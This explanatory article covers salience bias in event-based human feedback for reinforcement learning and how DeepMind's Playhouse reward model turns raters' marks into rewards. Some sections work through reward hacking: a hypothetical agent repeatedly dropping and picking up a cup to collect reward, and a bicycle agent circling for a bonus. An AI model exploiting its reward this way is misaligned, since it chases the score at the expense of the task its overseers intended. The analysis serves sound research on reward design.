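# Salience biases in event-based human feedback and what reward models inherit from them

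## How people give feedback by marking events in long episodes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of what those systems do. In its best-known use, people compare two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. When the behaviour lasts for minutes or hours, as with a robot moving around a house, developers sometimes ask annotators to watch a recording of the whole attempt and mark only the moments they consider successes or mistakes. This feedback can suffer from salience bias, a tendency to mark events because they catch the eye and overlook others that matter as much or more. A system trained on the marks may learn the same bias.

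### Rewards and reward models

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. At each step it receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the loop with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room's temperature, turns the heater on or off, and earns 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater on or off at random. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that led to points more probable, until the thermostat heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm.

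An episode is one complete run at a task, and a trajectory is the record of its observations and actions. Training aims to maximize total reward over the episode, but most methods discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.35 if it is ten steps ahead and 0.005 if it is fifty steps ahead, so heavy discounting leads an agent to favor rewards that come soon.

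In an invented example, a household agent has 300 seconds to bring a red cup to a table. It steers around a vase, shuts a cupboard somebody left open, and wastes two minutes. Then it picks up the cup, drops it, picks it up again and sets it down on the table within the time limit.

A programmer could score an episode with a rule that gives 1 point once a cup is on the table, but the agent would earn the same point if it smashed a vase on the way. Writing a rule is even harder when the request is in ordinary language. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives the example of asking someone to set a cup down near you, where a rule would have to cover every way of phrasing the request, every way of fulfilling it, and what counts as near.

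People can judge behaviour without a rule, but having a person give every reward directly rarely works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that it takes too much effort, training has to wait for each answer, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. The usual solution is a reward model, a second network that learns from human feedback on a sample of behaviour and then scores as much further behaviour as training requires. Because its scores replace the reward, its errors also affect episodes that no person has watched.

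Most reward models learn from choices rather than numbers. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. If the options A and B have the scores s(A) and s(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

where e is about 2.718. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a person picks A. Scores of 12 and 11 give 0.73 as well, since only the difference enters. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

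Training works backwards from people's choices, adjusting the scores until the formula's predicted probabilities fit those choices as closely as possible. If 80 people in 100 prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or 1.39. The difference therefore measures how reliably people prefer A, which need not be the same as how much better A is. If B has a trivial flaw that leads 95 people in 100 to choose A, the difference is 2.94, but if B has a grave flaw that most people overlook, so that only 60 in 100 choose A, the difference is 0.41.

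Even a perfect score for a whole episode doesn't show which actions earned it. Marvin Minsky raised this problem, called credit assignment, in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning from limited experience how much an action influenced an outcome. The crudest solution gives every step an equal share of the credit. In the red-cup episode, that would reward the two idle minutes along with the rest. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) points out that training then reinforces useless actions in episodes that succeed and suppresses useful ones in episodes that fail. If the cup had shattered, for example, the agent would have learned to be slightly less careful around vases.

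*The Horizon Gap* (2026) also criticizes spreading one final reward over dozens of actions, and episodes keep getting longer. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), software agents routinely take 50 to 100 turns or more on a task, while researchers have tested credit-assignment methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns.

### Four forms of feedback

Someone who has watched an episode often knows which part went wrong, but how much of that knowledge the reward model learns depends on the form of the feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a trade-off between judging long stretches, which gives people more context but leaves the credit-assignment problem unsolved, and judging single steps, which is tedious but produces feedback that is easy to learn from.

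The most common form of feedback is comparison, in which an annotator watches two episodes or segments and says which is better. Developers favour it because they assume, as *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) puts it, that people compare more easily than they score. But comparing two five-minute episodes takes ten minutes of viewing and produces only one answer, which doesn't identify the moment that decided it.

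An annotator can instead rate a single episode after watching it, say from 1 to 10, or as good, average or bad. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the three-level scale for its annotation platform. The annotator doesn't need a second episode for comparison, but has to apply their own scale consistently across episodes and judge each one from memory. Such judgments are subject to the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last.

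Rating every moment avoids the reliance on memory. In reward sketching, for example, the annotator draws a curve with the mouse while the recording plays, high where things are going well and low where they are not. For the red cup, this means judging all 300 seconds, including the 120 in which nothing happens. Lambert describes a similar approach for reasoning in language models, where reward models learn from labels that mark every step of an argument as correct, neutral or incorrect. In principle every moment is judged, but the work is laborious and the annotator has to stay attentive for the whole episode.

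With event marks, the annotator goes through the episode, chooses some moments to label positive or negative, and leaves the rest unmarked. DeepMind's team trained agents in a simulated house on such marks. Yuan and colleagues' keypoint feedback is similar, but annotators pick out the important time steps without calling them good or bad. In the paper's example, an agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door to reach its goal, and the important steps are picking up the key and opening the door. The case for keypoints is that long tasks often have only a few such decisions.

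### Why developers choose event marks

Asking people which of two episodes went better works as long as the episodes are comparable. It is hard to say, for example, whether an agent did better when it fetched a red cup or when it looked for a towel upstairs while its owner kept changing the request. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that in many real settings the starting conditions, or the task itself, differ from one episode to the next. DeepMind's team likens this to comparing apples and oranges. They also considered starting both episodes from the same position, but found this inadequate because a robot's surroundings are hard to reset and long interactions diverge even from an identical start.

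Event marks require only one episode. A positive mark means that the situation is better after the marked moment than before it, so the comparison is between two points with the same setting, objects and task. Kaufmann and colleagues call this inter-temporal feedback. It also makes credit assignment easier, because each mark is at or near the behaviour it concerns. Marking half a dozen events takes far less work than giving 300 ratings.

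When people mark events, the developer gives up control over which moments receive a judgement. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) distinguish reactive feedback, which a person gives when the system asks, from proactive feedback, which a person offers unprompted. Designers know how they sampled the behaviour the system asks about, but they don't know the pattern people follow when choosing for themselves. Event marks are proactive even when annotators are paid to supply them, because nobody has asked about any particular second. Metz and colleagues add that proactive feedback takes extra attention, because people must first find occasions to give it.

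The absence of a mark is hard to interpret. Metz and colleagues note that one can take it as tacit agreement. If an annotator places no mark where the agent steers around a vase, they may have thought the detour was fine, not seen it, or seen it but not thought it worth marking.

### Salience and importance

Salience is how readily an event draws an observer's attention, regardless of its importance to the task. An event's importance is how much better or worse the episode would have been had the event gone differently. Researchers have not settled on an exact measure of importance (Pignatelli and colleagues survey several candidates without choosing one), but this rough definition is enough to show that salience and importance can differ.

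The drop is the most salient event in the red-cup episode because it involves a sudden movement, presumably a noise, and an obvious mistake. Yet it delayed the task by only a few seconds. The detour round the vase may have mattered much more, since it avoided a collision and a broken vase could well be worse than a late cup, but on the recording it looks like ordinary walking. The dawdling used up 40 per cent of the available time, but there was no single moment at which something went wrong. Salience and importance do sometimes coincide. Setting the cup down, for example, is easy to see and is also the purpose of the task.

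Bias can first enter through which events an annotator notices. An annotator who watches a cup will miss events at the edge of the frame, and one who skims the recording for action will skip the quiet parts.

Bias can enter again when the annotator decides whether to mark an event. Suppose an agent that is meant to bring a cup to the table also shuts the cupboard. The annotator may notice and approve, but nobody asked for it, and it brings the cup no closer to the table. Some people will mark it as positive, some will leave it unmarked, and a strict annotator might count it as a distraction. Most people presumably also skip events that don't seem worth the effort of marking. Metz and colleagues suspect that this happens with the optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat systems, where a click probably means the answer was very good or very bad.

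Annotators can also put a mark in the wrong place. They will probably put a negative mark for the drop where the cup hits the floor, although the fault was a loose grip some moments before. The dawdling is even harder to place, because when it begins nobody can tell that it will last two minutes, and most of it is over by the time the annotator is sure.

The marking probability is the chance that an annotator marks a given kind of event when it occurs. It equals the chance of noticing the event multiplied by the chance of marking it once noticed. In a hypothetical example, if annotators notice the detour 30% of the time and mark it half the times they notice it, its marking probability is 0.15. If they notice the drop 95% of the time and mark it 90% of the times they notice it, its marking probability is about 0.86. Over 100 episodes containing both events, annotators would mark the drop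 about 86 times and the detour about 15 times.

Collecting more marks does not correct a bias that annotators share. Random errors would average out in a large enough sample, but if most annotators overlook the same events, adding more annotators only gives a more precise estimate of the same skewed proportions. Something similar happens when people compare texts. Lambert reports that annotators give too much weight to the opening of an answer, and that biases of this kind pass easily into the finished model.

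The red-cup episode contains at least seven things an annotator could mark: the detour, the cupboard, the two idle minutes, the first pick-up, the drop, the second pick-up and the setting down. The annotator has to choose which of these to mark, whether each mark is positive or negative, and at which second to place it. Someone who rewards both pick-ups but overlooks the drop gives this clumsy run one more positive mark than a clean run would have received.

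## A large system trained on event marks: DeepMind's Playhouse agents

The clearest published example of training on event marks is a 2022 project by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, reported in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. DeepMind's newer agents for simulated worlds get their rewards in other ways, so the project is now partly of historical interest, but it remains unusually well documented, including the wording of the raters' instructions.

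### The house and its players

The agents controlled an avatar in the Playhouse, a simulated house whose rooms, furniture and objects change from one episode to the next. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the report on the team's previous agent, mentions a living room, a pantry and a bathroom, with toys and household objects that an avatar can grasp, push and rotate. Two players share the house and can send each other messages. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, tries to carry them out or answer. Some setters could ask for whatever they liked. Others were given a prompt, such as to ask the solver to hand them something, and often a constraint, such as to refer to objects by colour.

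An episode lasted five minutes, and the setter decided when to move on to a new instruction. In the 2021 data, where people played both roles, setters gave about four instructions per episode, and each took 39 seconds on average. The average idling proportion was 0.69, apparently the share of time steps in which the player took no action. If so, raters had very little to mark in long parts of a typical recording.

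The team first trained an agent to imitate human solvers, a method called behavioural cloning. Without this stage an agent moves at random and talks nonsense, and Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) explains that people can hardly give feedback on such behaviour. Human setters then played with the imitation agent, and raters marked the recordings afterwards. They also marked episodes between two people, which mostly show good play, and episodes in which a second person took over the avatar whenever the agent was clearly failing. Those takeovers supplied examples of a mistake followed by its correction.

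### What the raters marked

Raters saw each episode from the solver's point of view, with the dialogue alongside, and slid the mouse to move backwards and forwards through it. They clicked on moments to mark them as positive or negative. The team wanted raters to browse quickly, but it is easy to miss a brief event when sliding through a five-minute recording. The paper doesn't report how much of each recording raters watched at normal speed.

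Under the written guidelines, a positive mark meant that the solver had completed an instruction or done something that brought it closer to completion, and a negative mark meant that the solver had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant. In the worked example, the instruction was to put an orange duck on a shelf in the bedroom. Picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf were positive events. Negative events included picking up another object, wandering into the wrong room, putting the duck in the wrong place and knocking things over.

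The rules for dialogue were stricter. Raters had to mark every utterance by the solver: positive if it was correct and relevant, and negative otherwise. They had much less freedom to choose which moments to judge, so salience bias should mainly affect the marks on movement.

Elsewhere the paper describes the raters' job as looking for "conspicuous progress" towards the goal and "conspicuous errors or mistakes". Conspicuous events are salient almost by definition, so any raters who overlooked quiet but important behaviour were to some extent doing what the team had asked.

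The instructions also treat accidents and their avoidance differently. A solver that knocks over a vase should get a negative mark, but the list includes no positive mark for steering around it. A rater who noticed and approved of the detour would have had no clear reason to mark it, unless they counted it as progress towards the goal.

Raters placed 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes. This averages about 14 marks per episode, or one every 21 seconds, and roughly four per instruction. The duck example contains three positive events, so marking the obvious milestones of each task would account for most of a typical episode's marks. The episodes total about three and a half years of recordings, while Google DeepMind says the whole project collected more than 25 years of interaction.

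Most episodes had a single rater, and the average was 1.2. The paper prints one episode that six people rated, showing their positive and negative marks along a timeline next to the dialogue. An enlarged section shows one rater's marks for an instruction to take a tissue roll to the bathtub. The rater marked picking up the roll and putting it in the right place as positive, and dropping it on the floor as negative. One episode cannot show how often raters agree, and the paper gives no measure of agreement for the others.

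### From marks to a trained agent

The team trained a reward model to give each moment of an episode a utility, a score that should rise across a positive mark and fall across a negative one. The agent's reward was the change in utility from one step to the next. In one example from the paper, a setter asks for a row of yellow fruit. The reward rises when the agent picks up a yellow fruit and again when it puts the fruit on the floor, and falls when the agent grabs a red one, all moments that human raters had also marked.

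The model learned about mistakes from artificial examples as well as human marks. For about a third of the episodes it drew in training, the team made a bad example by swapping the setter's instruction for one from another episode or by replacing something the solver had said. Behaviour unrelated to the instruction therefore counted against the agent even where no rater had marked it. These examples may have compensated for some errors that raters missed, but only errors of irrelevance, not ones such as a near collision or a clumsy grip.

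The team also trained a model to predict, at every time step, whether a rater would place a positive mark, a negative mark or none. They used its predictions directly as the reward. Agents trained this way did better than the imitation agent but significantly worse than those trained on utility.

For reinforcement learning, the team recreated the starting layout of a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's behaviour while a new agent acted freely. The replayed setter couldn't respond to the agent, for instance by answering a question. Throughout this stage, the agent also kept learning to imitate human players. Careful habits that earned no marks could therefore persist if people had shown them in the imitation data, so it is hard to tell from the finished agent's behaviour what it learned from the marks alone.

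### Results

In the most direct test, people played the setter in live five-minute episodes with the agent and reported whether it succeeded at each task. The agent trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the agent trained by imitation alone. The team's earlier imitation agent had succeeded 75% of the time in a separate round of tests in 2021. The paper gives the new agent's rate as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, which implies that human solvers succeeded about 96% of the time.

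The new agent also finished sooner, especially when following instructions. Training discounted later rewards, which favored finishing early whether or not any rater had marked a delay as negative, so the faster finishes may not mean that the marks discouraged dawdling.

Live testing is slow and expensive, and *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) adds that its results are hard to interpret because nobody can predict what the human players will do. The team therefore also used a fixed set of 162 difficult situations from earlier episodes. Each agent continued every situation ten times, and people judged each continuation a success or a failure. The agent trained with reinforcement learning again did better, and also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters.

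Automatic tests gave similar results. In the "Position" test, the agent has to put one named object next to another. Performance stopped improving after about 700,000 updates of imitation training, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The agent also improved on the other five tests, which covered going to places, lifting objects, naming colours, counting and saying whether something was present. For comparison, the team trained another agent on programmed rewards for these six tests. It did well on them but poorly on tasks that people set in their own words, which supports the case for learning rewards from people.

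Gains were smaller for spoken answers than for movement, even though raters had marked every utterance and had marked movement less completely. This is weak evidence about the value of complete marking, because speech and movement differ in many other ways, including how strongly the team weighted them in training.

The team then repeated the cycle on one kind of task, building towers. The imitation agent succeeded 28% of the time, according to Google DeepMind. Raters marked 55,000 of its episodes, and an agent trained on those marks reached 57%. Raters then marked another 66,000 episodes from the improved agent, and a second round of training raised the rate to 72%, compared with 61% for human players. Towers are probably a favourable case for event marks, because raters can easily see every block the agent adds or knocks down.

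All these tests measure whether the agent completed the task, and some also measure how long it took. An agent that knocked over a lamp while completing a task could still have counted as successful. The results are strong evidence that event marks can make an agent more competent, but much weaker evidence about behaviour that the marks might have left out.

### Limits that the team acknowledged

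The team worried most about long tasks. Raters tend to judge progress locally, because it is easier to say whether picking up a cup was right than whether it fitted into a good plan for the next few minutes. The method also treats every mark as equally important, so dropping a pillow would count as much as ruining the whole task. The team warned that if raters misjudge the intermediate steps, training will produce myopic agents, which neglect long-term consequences. Such an agent might hesitate to take an action that raters have often marked as a regression, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

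For example, suppose the orange duck is underneath a cushion. The agent has to move the cushion first, but the rating instructions list picking up an object other than the duck as a negative event. A hurried rater might not see the point of moving the cushion, though a thoughtful one would. Either way, the reward model could learn from many other episodes that picking up the wrong object is bad.

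The discount would make the hesitation worse. The team used a discount factor of 0.96, and the 2021 agent made 3.75 decisions per second. If the 2022 agent worked at the same rate and the discount applied to each decision, a reward about 4.5 seconds away would count half as much as an immediate one. If moving the cushion lowered utility by 1 but led to a gain of 3 twenty seconds later, the agent would value that gain at only 0.14, so it would leave the cushion alone even if the reward model scored both events perfectly.

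The team's proposed solution is to collect judgements over longer interactions, which makes feedback less frequent. People can also judge only behaviour they have seen. The reward model is therefore reliable only for behaviour close to that of the agents in its training data, and raters have to mark new episodes as the agent changes. The team did this for a single task, in the second round of tower building.

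### What the study did not measure

The paper does not estimate how many important events raters missed. That would have required a sample of episodes in which someone had examined every second, or in which the team had planted known errors. The paper also does not report how likely raters were to mark each kind of event, or how far the marks fell from the actions that caused a success or failure. The episodes with several raters could have shown which events only some of them marked, but not which events they all missed.

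The team also did not train agents on other forms of feedback, such as comparisons or ratings of every moment, for comparison. They argued that whole episodes were too dissimilar for people to compare. The study shows that agents improved with event marks, but not whether another form of feedback would have rewarded different behaviour.

### Rewards in DeepMind's later agents

Work in the same simulated house soon moved towards a simpler label. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) used recordings in which raters had said whether the agent completed its task and, if so, at which frame. Where raters disagreed, the researchers used the majority verdict on success and the median of the chosen frames. They then trained Flamingo, a model that processes both images and text, to recognise success in short clips. Raters marked only the moment of completion,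 so intermediate progress and mistakes no longer received marks. Du and colleagues wanted a detector that would cope with unfamiliar tasks and surroundings, because models trained on human preferences often need laborious new annotation for each.

*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) bases its reward on how much better the current image matches a written description of the goal than descriptions of other things. It uses no marks on the agent's behaviour.

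DeepMind's next large project was SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in many video games and research environments, including the Playhouse. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained it by imitation and by having it predict when a goal was complete, with no learned reward. Most of its tasks took less than about ten seconds, which largely avoided the problem of long episodes. The researchers used human judgments only to evaluate the agent. Typically, five people judged each recording as a whole, and they had to fail an agent that did something irrelevant first, even if it later completed the task.

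*SIMA 2* (2025) describes SIMA's successor, which brought back reinforcement learning. The agent earns rewards when a program confirms that it completed a task or answered a question correctly, and some tasks carry extra rewards for following instructions well. The Playhouse is still one of the training environments.

In games where no such program is available, DeepMind's Gemini model scores a recording of the whole attempt from 0 to 100. The rubric covers task completion and directedness, meaning the absence of unnecessary actions, so irrelevant behaviour is still penalised, as it was in the Playhouse. Human judgement now enters through the rubric, which the developers adjusted on a small set of examples until Gemini's scores agreed with people's choices between pairs of recordings. Nobody has to decide which moments to mark, but a single score for the whole attempt brings back the credit-assignment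 problem.

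## What the training loss makes of marks and of silence

A list of marks doesn't show how much each event was worth, so the reward model has to turn the marks into numerical scores. It learns to do this by minimising a loss, a formula that measures how badly its current scores fit the data. The Playhouse team's loss covers the unmarked stretches as well as the marks, so a rater's silence also affects the reward.

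### Comparing two moments of one episode

DeepMind's team called their method inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) modelling. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to two moments of the same episode instead of two different episodes. The network takes in everything the agent has seen and heard up to a given moment and produces a utility, U, for the episode so far. If the earlier moment has utility u1 and the later one u2, the probability that a rater prefers the later moment is

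s(u2 − u1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u2 − u1)))

The appendix of *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the procedure in pseudocode. The program draws an episode with its marks and goes through every pair of moments in it. The loss for each pair depends on the marks that lie between the two moments:

| Marks between the two moments | Loss | Effect of training |
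|---|---|---|
| Only positive | −ln s(u2 − u1) | Utility rises |
| Only negative | −ln s(u1 − u2) | Utility falls |
| Both kinds | None | The program skips the pair |
| None | C × (u2 − u1)² | Utility stays level |

Suppose a rater marks the first pick-up of the red cup as positive. If utility rises by 1 between the moment before the pick-up and the moment after it, the loss is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if utility stays level and 1.31 if it falls by 1. Training therefore pushes the later utility up. The loss is the same whether there is one positive mark between the two moments or five.

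The constant C sets how strongly training penalizes changes in utility where the rater has placed no mark. If utility rises by 0.5 during the detour round the vase and the rater leaves it unmarked, the loss is 0.25 × C. Silence thus counts as evidence that nothing changed. The main text of the paper omits this term and describes training only on pairs with marks between them. The list of training settings gives no value for C.

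Skipping pairs with both kinds of mark between them also discards some useful comparisons. Suppose a rater marks the drop as negative and the second pick-up as positive. The agent is holding the cup both before the drop and after the recovery, so the two moments should have about the same utility, but the program never compares them because both kinds of mark lie between them. For the same reason, it skips most pairs of moments that are far apart. If 70% of marks were positive and the signs fell at random, a stretch with five marks, which lasts about a minute and three quarters at the Playhouse average, would have marks of a single kind only 17% of the time.

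### From marking probability to reward

The paper doesn't work out what reward a given kind of event ends up with, but simple calculus gives an answer. Take an event that raters mark as positive with probability m and otherwise leave unmarked, and let D be the rise in utility across it, which is the reward the agent receives. Over many episodes, the average loss for the moments just before and just after the event is

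−m ln s(D) + (1 − m) C D²

The first term falls as D grows, and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the value at which they balance:

m s(−D) = 2C (1 − m) D

This equation has no simple closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it numerically for any m. For negative marks, the result is the same with the sign reversed. The table gives D for three marking probabilities and three values of C, along with the ratio between the highest and lowest reward.

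| Marking probability | C = 0.1 | C = 1 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.74 | 1.11 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.22 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.0028 |
| Ratio of 0.9 to 0.1 | 11 | 41 | 73 |

With C = 1, an event that raters mark with probability 0.9 gets about forty times the reward of one they mark with probability 0.1, although they mark it only nine times as often. This is because D depends on the odds of a mark, m/(1 − m), which are 9 to 1 for the first event and 1 to 9 for the second, a factor of 81. The logistic function then flattens the larger reward, which roughly halves that ratio. A larger C brings the ratio closer to 81, and a smaller one shrinks it. Without knowing C, nobody can say how far the Playhouse model exaggerated differences in marking, but any positive C gives more reward to whatever raters mark more often.

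In the red-cup example, raters mark the detour with probability 0.15 and the drop with probability 0.855. With C = 1, the learned reward is 0.043 for the detour and −0.87 for the drop. Raters mark the drop about six times as often as the detour, but its reward is about twenty times as large in magnitude.

If C is zero, silence has no effect. An event that attracts only positive marks then has no best value of D, because the loss keeps falling as D grows, however rare the marks are. In practice training would stop, and raters would sometimes disagree. When an event gets both positive and negative marks, the best D is the natural logarithm of the ratio of positive to negative marks. Suppose that over 100 episodes the detour gets 14 positive marks and 1 negative, while the drop gets 6 positive and 78 negative. The detour's reward is 2.64 and the drop's is −2.56, almost equal in size. The reward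 now reflects how far the people who marked an event agreed about it, regardless of how many left it unmarked. The disadvantage is that a handful of stray clicks can give a trivial event a large reward.

These calculations treat each event on its own. Other marks nearby would change the figures somewhat, but they wouldn't add reward to an event that nobody ever marks. The moments just before and just after such an event have the same marks between them and every other moment of the episode, so swapping their utilities would leave the total loss unchanged. Since the loss is also convex (bowl-shaped) and C is positive, it is lowest when the two utilities are equal, which makes the event's reward exactly zero. A real network only approximates this solution, and may give an unmarked event some reward because it resembles a marked one.

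### Predicting the marks themselves

The team's alternative model predicts the marks directly and is autoregressive, meaning that it also takes its own earlier predictions into account. While the agent trains, the program draws a mark at random from the predicted probabilities and uses it as a reward of 1, −1 or 0. If the predictions are accurate, an event that raters mark as positive 90% of the time earns 0.9 on average, and one that they mark as positive 10% of the time earns 0.1. The ratio is 9, so this model exaggerates differences in marking less than IBT does with C = 1.

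The autoregressive model nevertheless produced a weaker agent than IBT, so a reward that follows marking frequency more closely doesn't necessarily train better behaviour. The paper doesn't explain the result, but timing may be part of the reason. A five-minute episode has 1,125 steps at the 2021 agent's speed, and raters marked only about 14 of them. The autoregressive model has to predict which of those steps a rater will click on. In IBT, a click that comes a second late still lies between most of the same pairs of moments. Drawing the reward at random also adds noise.

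### Care, small mistakes and grave ones

Both models give the detour little or no direct reward, but the agent still has a reason to go round the vase. Knocking over a vase is on the team's list of negative events, and raters would probably notice it. An agent that sometimes hits vases during training would lose utility each time and learn to avoid them. But it gets the same reward for passing a centimetre from the vase as for passing at arm's length, and the wider path takes longer. It would learn to leave a margin of safety only by hitting vases, and it may hit too few to learn much.

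A serious mistake and a trivial one get the same penalty if raters mark them equally often. Dropping a plastic cup on a carpet and smashing the vase would each get a penalty of 0.87 if raters marked each with probability 0.855. The formula implies that a serious mistake can even get a smaller penalty than a trivial one. Suppose the agent sets the cup down at the edge of the table, where somebody will soon knock it off, and only one rater in ten marks this as negative. With C = 1, the penalty is 0.027, about a thirtieth of the penalty for the harmless drop.

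The rules for dialogue probably distort the reward in another way. Raters had to mark every utterance, so the marking probability for a correct answer should be close to 1. At 0.98, a correct answer would get a reward of 2.28, twice that of a pick-up that raters mark 90% of the time. The difference comes from the instruction to mark all speech, not from the value of the answer. When the team updated the agent's policy, it weighted speech at 0.1 and movement at 0.5, which would have offset some of the difference.

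### When picking up and dropping pays

The Playhouse network computes utility from the whole history of the episode, so it can give a higher utility to an episode in which the agent has picked up the cup twice than to one in which it has done so once, even if the cup is in its hand both times. An agent could then gain by dropping the cup and picking it up again. If utility depended only on where the cup was, picking it up would raise utility by exactly as much as dropping it had lowered it. The loss does not force the gain from a pick-up to match the penalty for a drop, especially as the program skips the pairs that span both a drop and a recovery.

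Suppose raters mark each pick-up with probability 0.9 and each soft drop onto the carpet with probability 0.5. With C = 1, each cycle of dropping and picking up adds 1.11 − 0.22 = 0.89 to utility, and the agent could repeat the cycle until the episode ended.

Reinforcement learning has a well-known way to prevent such loops. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm had reported that an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal went round in circles to collect a bonus meant to guide it. A year later Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses that don't have a particular form. The safe form is

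γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, s and s′ are the situations before and after a step, and Φ, the potential, is a score for each situation. As Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, when an agent adds up these bonuses with discounting, each potential cancels against the next until only the starting one remains. Every policy gets the same total, so no loop can increase it. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the proof to potentials that depend on the whole history, which means that history alone does not make loops profitable.

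The Playhouse reward, U(x′) − U(x), looks similar but lacks the discount factor. With a discount of 0.96, it equals a bonus of the safe form plus 0.04 × U(x′), so the agent in effect receives 4% of its current utility at every step. Anything that raises utility and keeps it high therefore continues to add reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that rewards without the discount correction are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

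Adding the missing factor would not have helped the Playhouse team. The guarantee applies to a bonus added to a separate task reward, and their agent had no task reward. With the correction, the agent's discounted total reward would have been almost the same whatever it did, so it would have had nothing to learn from.

Robot researchers who keep a separate task reward can use the correction. *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate a robot's progress from 0 to 1, then adds the discounted difference between successive estimates to a reward for completing the task. When a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the loss requires the estimate after the drop to be lower than the estimates before the drop and after the recovery. The upper limit of 1 also prevents progress from growing indefinitely. In 40 simulated tasks, the method raised average success by 18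 percentage points over the task reward alone.

No published result shows Playhouse agents dropping things in order to pick them up again. The agents also kept learning to imitate people, which would discourage this behavior, and raters who saw it would soon stop marking the pick-ups as positive. The reward model would reflect this change only if the team collected new marks.

### What the discount adds

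With the Playhouse discount of 0.96, a reward 50 steps away keeps 0.96^50, or 13%, of its value. At the 3.75 observations a second in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, 50 steps last about 13 seconds. If a loose grip leads to a drop 13 seconds later, the drop's penalty of 0.87 therefore shrinks to 0.11 when discounted back to the moment of gripping. Over the 39 seconds that an average instruction took in the 2021 data, a reward shrinks to about 0.25% of its value.

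Discounting also affects the choice between finishing the task and repeating part of it. Suppose the agent is holding the cup 50 steps from the table, where setting it down earns 1.11. Going straight to the table is worth 0.14 now. If the agent first drops the cup for a penalty of 0.22, picks it up again eight steps later and then goes to the table, the discounted total is 0.68.

The advantage disappears if raters mark drops nearly as often as pick-ups. With the earlier marking probability of 0.855, the drop subtracts 0.87 and the detour through a second pick-up is worth only 0.04, so the agent does better to carry on. In this example, the loop is better than carrying on only if raters mark fewer than about 83% of drops, compared with 90% of pick-ups.

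### Could marking frequency track importance?

A developer might reply that raters mark some events more often because those events are more important. If so, the extra reward for frequently marked events would be useful. The share of raters who click might show how important an event is, which a single binary click can't.

Research on learning from positive and unlabelled data, where only some of the positive examples are labelled and nothing else is, has studied a similar problem. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) discusses the assumption that people are less likely to label a positive example the more it resembles a negative one. Under that assumption, the labels still put the examples in the right order. The equation for D likewise gives a larger reward to any event with a higher marking probability, so if raters always marked more important events more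 often, the reward model would rank events correctly by importance.

The detour and the drop already break this condition, because raters notice a clatter more easily than a careful path. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) write in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that most positive and unlabelled data suffer from selection biases, for example because the more obvious positives are the ones that get labelled. Obviousness matches importance for some events, such as setting the cup on the table, but not for others.

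A correct ranking isn't enough, because an agent adds rewards up and trades them off against each other. The rewards also have to reflect whether one broken vase is as bad as two dropped cups or as bad as fifty. Solving the equation for the marking probability shows how often raters would have to mark an event to give it a particular reward. With C = 1, a reward of 0.1 requires a marking probability of 0.30 and a reward of 1 requires 0.88, a difference raters could plausibly produce. But a reward of 2 requires 0.97, and a reward of 10 requires raters to miss no more than about one event in 440,000. A single stray click of the opposite sign would spoil the estimate. Marking frequency can therefore distinguish minor events from moderately important ones, but hardly a serious mistake from a disaster, because raters already mark both nearly every time.

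How often an action is marked can also change for reasons unrelated to its importance. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy of diminishing returns, in which a trainer gradually praises a good action less as the agent adopts it. The action is as important as before, but the trainer no longer needs to encourage it. Raters who mark recordings aren't teaching a live agent, so they may do this less. But if they tire of marking routine successes, the reward for the most reliable behaviour will shrink with each new round of marks.

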